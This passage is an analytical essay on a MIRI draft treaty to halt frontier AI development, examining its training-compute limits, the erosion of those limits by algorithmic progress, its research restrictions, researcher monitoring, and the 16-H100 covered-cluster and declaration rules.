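| gpt-oss-120B | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | 5 |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | $10^{25}$ | 10 |
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 38 |
| US reporting threshold (revoked) | $10^{26}$ | 100 |
| Grok-3 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 500 |

In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. There may well have been larger runs. Epoch acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

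Grok 4 would be legal under some of the rival drafts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path* both set the ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP and require licences from $10^{25}$. A ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP would not have stopped any of the runs for which Epoch has an estimate.

A smaller run can also produce a leading model. In December 2026, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. Anthropic's figure is certainly bad for a ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP. The MIRI limit has more margin, because a model trained with $10^{25}$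 FLOP, a tenth of Anthropic's figure, would still be ten times over it.

The legal thresholds in the table trigger duties but do not ban training. In the European Union, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California used the same figure in its frontier AI law later that year.

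Supporters of these laws favor high thresholds because they exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That may change, since Epoch projected in 2025 that there would be about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The argument does not support the MIRI draft, whose approval threshold is a thousand times lower than the European one and would affect many universities and small companies.

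Inspectors could not just use the existing system of enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on figures from developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. This may be good enough when a false figure only lets a company avoid some paperwork, but under a ban the company would have much more to gain from lying, and its government might help it do so.

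### Models that nobody can recall

A model's parameters, or weights, are just a file. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot delete. In 2024 data, Epoch AI found that almost half the known models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP had downloadable weights.

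A developer that has kept its weights private could promise to delete them, but how other states could verify the deletion is still an unsolved problem. *The Closing Window* describes how ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves many checkpoints. The developer might also try to extract a copy from secure hardware, which would be easier for it than for an outsider.

This is why the MIRI draft leaves old models in use but limits how much further training people can give them. The limit would rule out some important improvements. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3. This took up to about $10^{24}$ FLOP, based on Scher and colleagues' rounded figures for the two models, which is perhaps ten times what Article IV would allow.

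Small clusters are a weak point in the ban. With efficient 8-bit arithmetic, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep undeclared would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but only 73 days to reach the post-training limit. Someone with an open model could therefore pass that limit at a site that inspectors have no routine reason to visit.

### How well FLOP measures danger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it rises with a model's abilities and is easy to measure early and to check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes a similar view, and suggests using tests of finished models to adjust the threshold over time. Such tests cannot reliably trigger a pause, because they may miss unknown risks.

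Models trained with more computing appear to be more capable. Epoch AI compared models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the amount of computing used to train them. Most models trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing. The MIRI limit is therefore roughly where models in that comparison began to do clearly better than guessing, though newer methods get better results from the same amount of computing.

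Epoch has also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate the training compute of closed models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, which took $10^{24}$ FLOP, scored like a model that had taken $4.6 \times 10^{24}$. An error of that size is tolerable if the limit only needs to be roughly right, but a model trained below the limit can easily outscore one trained above it. Epoch did not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship may be different for them.

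Among the most advanced models, a larger training run does not always produce a markedly more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training.

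In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objects to the whole approach. She argues that the relationship between computing and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate our ability to predict which abilities appear at each scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that different kinds of model need vastly different amounts of computing, and that training computing doesn't measure how widely people use a model. It recommends using training computing, if at all, as a cheap first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny.

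Heim and Koessler also want a filter, and they warn against using computing alone to decide what a developer must do. The MIRI draft does almost exactly that. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer completes some paperwork and continues, but a ban would prevent the model from existing. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because the second stage of a filter, testing the model, usually comes after training, which they think may be too late. Their argument is persuasive for models that could be catastrophic as soon as they exist. It is a much weaker argument for setting the limit at $10^{24}$ rather than, say, $10^{25}$, a choice they justify by caution.

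A low limit does not help with abilities that a model gains at inference. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. Epoch AI found that AI abilities began to improve faster around the time developers scaled up both inference and reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. *Beyond Training* finds that the existing legal thresholds do not cover inference, and concludes that they are useful for screening models but cannot govern what happens after training.

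*The Closing Window* suggests that the problem may be manageable if dangerous abilities need a great deal of inference, since only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But inspectors would also need a rule against such inference. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run, so a large monitored cluster could run thousands of copies of an old model indefinitely without breaking any of the three limits.

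## Algorithmic progress and the restriction on research

Even if every state obeyed the training limit, models built under it would improve each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. They call this algorithmic progress, though some of it comes from better training data. The MIRI draft would restrict research to try to stop it, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

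### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and started from a standard formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants. Adding parameters or data reduces the loss, and training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the parameters and data by a factor that grows every year. They estimated how fast that factor had to grow to fit the models' scores.

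One study estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which Scher and colleagues round to three.

At threefold a year, methods improve by a factor of $3^5 = 243$ in five years. A run at the $10^{24}$ limit would then produce a model as good as one that took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start, more than ten times what GPT-4 took. To hold ability constant, states would have to lower the limit:

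$$\frac{10^{24}}{243} \approx 4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This limit is below the monitored band, and 16 H100s running at 40% of their half-precision peak could reach it in seven or eight days. Without the rounding, the new limit would be $7 \times 10^{21}$, still below the band. At the slow end of the confidence interval, it would be about $5 \times 10^{22}$, which would leave developers a narrow range of legal, monitored runs.

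The rule on clusters weakens in the same way. After three years at this rate, an undeclared cluster would have to be 27 times smaller, or less than one H100, to be as safe as 16 H100s are now. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think doing so would be wrong.

### Newer and faster estimates

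Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Unlike Ho and colleagues' figure, this includes post-training. The essay also lists Scher's 2025 estimate of 20-fold (80% range from 2 to 200), which is far above the treaty paper's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. The ranges are wide partly because developers seldom publish how much computing they used and because models soon get near-perfect scores on any one test.

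A subtler problem is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with the LSTM, an older network design, and measured a gain of only about eightfold for runs of around $10^{15}$ FLOP. Extrapolated to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This estimate goes far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used about $10^{18}$ FLOP.

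If the finding holds, a treaty that caps the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. Some of what looks like steady invention would be a few good ideas yielding larger gains as companies trained larger models, and a cap would stop those gains from growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves about 10% of compute at $10^{20}$ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Developers held below $10^{24}$ would never get the full benefit. Ho and colleagues also warn that their trend is not good evidence that very small models will ever match much larger ones.

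The table shows what each rate would mean for the treaty if it continued unchanged.

| Improvement a year | Source | What a $10^{24}$ FLOP run would be worth after five years | Time until the limit would have to fall to $10^{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 4.2 years |
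| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | $10^{29}$ | 2 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's 2025 estimate | $3.2 \times 10^{30}$ | 1.5 years |

The last two rows are probably absurd as forecasts for runs this small. But even the slowest rate uses up the whole monitored band within six years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

Algorithmic progress is uneven, so states could not keep up with it by lowering the limit on a schedule. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). That one idea would be equivalent to about two years of average progress. A treaty body would get little warning of another such advance, and somebody might train a model that uses it before the body changed the limit.

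### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

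This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress is seven times as fast, because a company can also reduce loss by using more computing power. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. It could then increase the size of its runs quickly with chips it already had. If so, the new slope is a poor guide to the future, though a treaty body would still have to cope with two years of progress arriving in a few months.

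Pachocki suggests using loss as a measure for shared safety standards. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring them. Better methods would not weaken this limit as they would a FLOP limit, because a developer with a more efficient method would reach the agreed loss sooner and have to stop.

However, loss measures only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lists this as a drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, because reinforcement learning teaches a model much of what makes it useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out nearly three years later. OpenAI had made most of its progress in post-training, including the shift to reasoning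 models, and a loss limit would have allowed nearly all of it. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into pieces, so inspectors could not easily compare different companies' models. A treaty could use loss alongside FLOP, but would still need some way to deal with research.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four kinds of restricted research:

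- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from every party, would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue if the state monitored it and let the division review it. States would have to prevent Banned research, and they could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not specify which activities belong in each class, so a chip designer could not tell from it whether their work would be monitored or banned.

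The draft allows research on particular applications, as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities. Its examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

The ban on decentralised training protects the 16-chip rule. If somebody linked 100 undeclared clusters of 16 H100s over the internet, the combined 1,600 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 18 days, compared with a little over five years for a single cluster. In practice, slow connections would waste much of that speed, and research on decentralised training is largely about reducing this loss.

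More efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity for the same computing. New manufacturing methods could let more companies make AI chips, so that states could no longer track production through a handful of suppliers. The drawback of restricting research in these areas is that permitted AI would not get cheaper to run through better chips.

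The restriction also extends beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms, which the division could restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Such methods might need so little computing that they would fall below any training limit.

### Where research becomes illegal

The draft bans "significant" or "dramatic" improvements, but small ones compound. A method that makes training 10% more efficient is hardly dramatic, but twelve such methods in a year would make it $1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$ times as efficient, which is about the threefold annual improvement that worries the drafters. The division would have to restrict small improvements too, or accept that the limit will weaken.

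It is also hard to tell in advance whether research will improve one application or AI in general. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. An official reading a proposal for this work could reasonably have approved it as application-specific research. Nobody could have been sure that nearly every general-purpose model would later use the same design.

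It is also unclear whether Article VIII, which restricts "methods for training", covers a company that only writes better training material for its models. This matters because Epoch AI thinks most of the measured progress may come from better data, for example through filtering, synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3% as much computing to train.

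Scher and colleagues leave these questions to the Research Controls division, which would update the definitions and answer queries from researchers before they start work. They compare it to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes day-to-day decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. Article IX also requires each state to set up a secure channel for laboratories to report accidental discoveries.

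### Keeping track of researchers

Developing a new algorithm produces no heat signature and requires no factory, so Article IX has states keep track of the people who might do it. Each state's enforcement agency would stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The punishments may need to be severe, and in a footnote Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

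Other states would want their own evidence, so the draft adds three checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. The division could monitor where these people work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

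The practicality of monitoring researchers depends on how many there are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors named in the papers and announcements for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, got 2,708, and then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. The people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and several million or more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two governments could interview 5,000 people a year, and perhaps 70,000 with a large enough staff, but not millions.

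These estimates date from 2025, and AI now does much more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

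If a treaty counts people, it matters how much more each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times as much. Because computing also contributes to overall progress, doubling that progress through research alone requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by a factor of roughly four to nine, the square of that speedup. Cotra raises the figure to ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

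Others read the same evidence differently. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models showed a similar speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic may just have got the same benefit later. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would bring AI's share of the speed-up below half.

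If Cotra is even roughly right, the 5,000 matters less than it did. A hidden team of 20 might do as much thinking in a year as it once did in ten, and employment records would not show how many AI agents it was using. Those agents would run as permitted inference, which inspectors would have to check separately. The team would still need chips to test its ideas, though. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. With ten times the labour but a hundredth of the computing, the team's speed would be:

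$$10^{0.55} \times 0.01^{0.45} \approx 0.45$$

So it would progress less than half as fast as the same team with no AI help and full access to chips. The exponents are uncertain, but the result suggests that as AI takes over more research, states should rely less on watching researchers and more on controlling chips. Tadepalli also concludes that his findings favour limits on research computing.

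### Free speech and useful science

A ban on publishing and teaching would face an immediate challenge in American courts. The nearest legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, or "born secret", even when a private citizen works it out alone. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment.

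Restrictions on hydrogen bomb designs are weak support for a much broader ban on AI research. Few people had a legitimate use for those designs, whereas companies and universities use machine learning every day, and much of the knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues also cite American controls on cryptography, which treated encryption as a military item for export purposes until 1996. Those controls show that a government can restrict mathematics for decades, but also that such restrictions can end, as strong encryption is now standard on phones.

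They suggest that states begin by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That seems true of most researchers. But the restrictions would also make AI research less open, and foreign observers would lose one of their easiest ways of seeing what a country's scientists are doing.

Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", and accept that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within it. That hope may be too optimistic, because the ban is meant to prevent some advances that would be useful in other fields. They point out that AI learns from data much less efficiently than people do, which suggests that far better algorithms are possible. A method that learned from fewer examples would help doctors studying a rare disease, but it is also what the ban is meant to prevent. Alignment research has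 a similar problem, because a method that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more capable. Article VIII contains no exemption for this research, even though the halt is supposed to give researchers time to do it.

### Precedents for restraint

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own work. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but let most of the field continue with precautions. This gave biologists a good reason to cooperate. An AI researcher would have much less reason to cooperate with a treaty that made their whole speciality illegal.

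Paying researchers to do other work might help. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. The drafters cite it as a precedent for monitoring employment, but it also shows that states can offer researchers something better than punishment. Paying all 5,000 technical staff a million dollars a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford. Project Overcast, another of the drafters' examples, is less encouraging, because the German rocket engineers hired by the United States after the Second World War continued to build rockets.

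None of this would reliably expose a small secret project. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large one with many researchers and chips, but say that a few people exploring a new kind of AI might need only ordinary hardware. To stop small projects, the treaty would depend on whistleblowers and the fear of being caught. The ban could still be worthwhile even if it only slowed progress. If it halved the pace, so that a threefold improvement took two years instead of one, five years of progress would weaken the training limit about 16-fold instead of 243-fold, and states could compensate by cutting the limit to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That calculation assumes gradual progress, and one secret discovery as large as the transformer would equal almost four years of progress at the halved pace.

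## Which GPU clusters are covered, and how they are declared

Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so a great deal depends on which clusters the MIRI draft requires states to declare and which it lets people keep anywhere.

### What counts as a covered cluster

Article II defines a covered cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

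- they are in the same physical location;
- the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- a network lets them run workloads together.

Scher and colleagues add up different chips using total processing performance, a measure from American export controls. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 15,840 whether it does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, so an owner can't make a cluster look smaller by quoting its speed in a different number format. The threshold for a covered cluster is 253,440.

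Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they fall outside the definition. Adding a third in the same building makes them a covered cluster. A single GB200 NVL72, an NVIDIA rack of 72 chips, is well above the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its speed as 162,000 trillion half-precision operations per second, which works out to about 164 H100-equivalents. At the same speed per chip, one server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200s comes to about 18, so it is covered on its own.

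Ordinary home computers are well below the threshold. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300, so 48 of them in one building would make a covered cluster. Home connections are also too slow to meet the second test. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second, about 1/400 of the 25-gigabit threshold.

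The third test is much broader. Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people lend their home computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, or very roughly 2,500 H100-equivalents. The project doesn't train AI models, but the draft's definition of AI chips may include other hardware that people can repurpose, and gaming cards can run AI. Under a literal reading of the test, Folding@home would be a covered cluster, and states would have to move thousands of people's computers into a declared building.

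The definition doesn't mention ownership either. Three companies that each rent space for one eight-chip H100 server in the same commercial data centre would together have a covered cluster, perhaps without knowing it.

### The arithmetic behind 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits in Article IV. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, with the chips achieving half their peak speed:

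$$16 \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.58 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

At that speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the monitored band begins, and two years to reach $10^{24}$, where the ban begins. Somebody with an undeclared cluster could therefore easily enter the monitored band but would have to train for a very long time to break the ban. A thousand H100s would reach that limit in under 12 days.

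| Cluster | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 17 hours | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The drafters call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and real runs can be much less efficient. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports that a large open-source training run achieved 21.5% of peak on GB200 hardware. At that efficiency, 16 H100s would need more than four and a half years even with 8-bit arithmetic. But a treaty should probably be designed for an efficient cheater, so two years is a sensible planning figure.

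The threshold of 16 chips should hardly affect hobbyists, since few own that many. One reason Scher and colleagues didn't set it lower is that authorities would already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips. But they accept that the technical body might have to lower it to 8. MIRI acknowledges in a footnote to the September version of the definitions (*Article II*, If Anyone Builds It) that 16 is twice the limit Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book.

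Better training methods could force that reduction fairly soon. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about half the computing that GPT-3 took in 2020. Under the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s could do that much computing in about four months.

### Too low or too high

Some commenters think a limit of 16 H100s is needlessly strict. The largest known training runs took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to match one. One suggestion is a limit of 64 H100s, derived by requiring a frontier run to take 50 years and allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods.

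Most of this disagreement is about the training limit. An undeclared cluster of 64 H100s would reach MIRI's limit in six months. If a treaty banned only runs above $10^{27}$, as Aguirre proposes, a cluster would need 16,000 H100s to reach the limit in two years, so the cluster-size threshold could be a thousand times higher. The tenfold allowance also looks small for 50 years. If methods improved threefold a year, they would use it up in a little over two years.

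The US government once proposed a much higher threshold. According to Rahman, Executive Order 14110 and a draft rule to implement it would have required companies to report clusters faster than $10^{20}$ operations per second with links above 300 gigabits per second. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s at half precision, or 6,000 times MIRI's threshold. The US rule was meant only to help the government locate the largest clusters, and it did not require anyone to stop using them.

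Other critics worry instead that many small clusters could train one model together over the internet. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, concludes that the 16-chip limit is not enough by itself and proposes also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

### How far decentralised training has come

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Developers therefore put them in one building with very fast links. Researchers have been finding ways for the chips to communicate less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two results of this work that policymakers often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run across several large clusters, and decentralised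 training, in which a community of contributors pools its chips.

Distributed training already works well. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of its single-site speed. Companies have a strong reason to split training across sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

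A rule based only on whether one building is big enough for a forbidden run could miss chips spread over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. The MIRI draft would still cover these, because each site would have 5,000 chips, about 300 times the draft's threshold, and would count as a covered cluster on its own.

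Decentralised training is harder for the treaty to cover. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest frontier models. The computing used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and if both trends continued they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely within the decade. It expected the projects to have more trouble getting enough chips than dealing with slow connections, which it considered manageable.

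Three months later, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests.

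Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, about a thousand times less than Grok 4, so decentralised projects like this pose little risk for now to a treaty with a ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP. But that is nearly half of MIRI's limit, and at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, a decentralised run would have passed that limit by the middle of 2026.

The project is weaker evidence against the 16-chip line because Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, about 18 H100-equivalents. Every participant would therefore have been running a covered cluster, which inspectors would have known about if the participant's government complied.

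An open project like this could hardly continue under the treaty. It would fall in the monitored band, but it has no single training facility for inspectors to visit. Under the third test, all the participants together would count as one covered cluster. Article VIII's ban on research into decentralised training would stop anyone from improving the methods openly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more fundamental objection by Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that to govern it, governments would need total control of distributed computing. The paper warns that if decentralised training methods keep scaling, frontier runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade, which would be a serious problem for a halt meant to last several decades. But decentralised training still needs many chips, so export controls remain useful,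 as Kryś and colleagues point out.

### The first 120 days

Article V gives each state 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and any serial numbers. The state updates it at least every 90 days. Inspectors may visit sites, compare inventories with documents, and accompany the local authorities when they move chips.

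Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is very burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. They suggest the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

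States may not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and the technical body can order them to use fewer sites. The draft suggests that every covered cluster be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. States also may not split a cluster into groups of 16 to avoid declaring it, or rotate small groups among sites to confuse inspectors.

Scher and colleagues see destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative at present, because today's chips lack the security features that would let inspectors monitor them remotely. Declaring sites has good precedents. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

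The 120-day deadline is less convincing because the article applies it both to locating chips and to moving them. Scher and colleagues expect states to locate large data centres in days or weeks, but admit that moving the smaller clusters could take longer because operators might first have to build more space for them. States could declare clusters where they stand within 120 days, and the drafters could allow more time to move them.

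The rules on transfers also need work because they set no minimum size. Under Article V, a state must give 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. This makes sense for a shipment of 1,000 chips, but a laboratory would also need an international body's permission to sell one used H100. That is far stricter than the drafters' own notes, under which states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

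Repairs would add to the paperwork. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, nearly three times a day. Operators of a cluster that size could not wait two weeks each time they needed to send out a chip or bring in a replacement. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, but replacing a broken chip would not qualify. A standing approval for repairs, with a log for inspectors to check, would solve most of this problem.

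### Starting with the largest clusters

Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative. States would declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and every one with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. Smaller clusters would follow in later stages.

The number of sites is a strong argument for covering them in stages. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. That is enough for at most 157 data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or 1,570 of 10,000, but more than 900,000 clusters just above the 16-chip threshold. The real numbers must be far lower, since many chips are in the largest sites and others are in groups too small to count. Even so, a new inspectorate could plausibly visit every site in the first stage within weeks, but not every site in the last.

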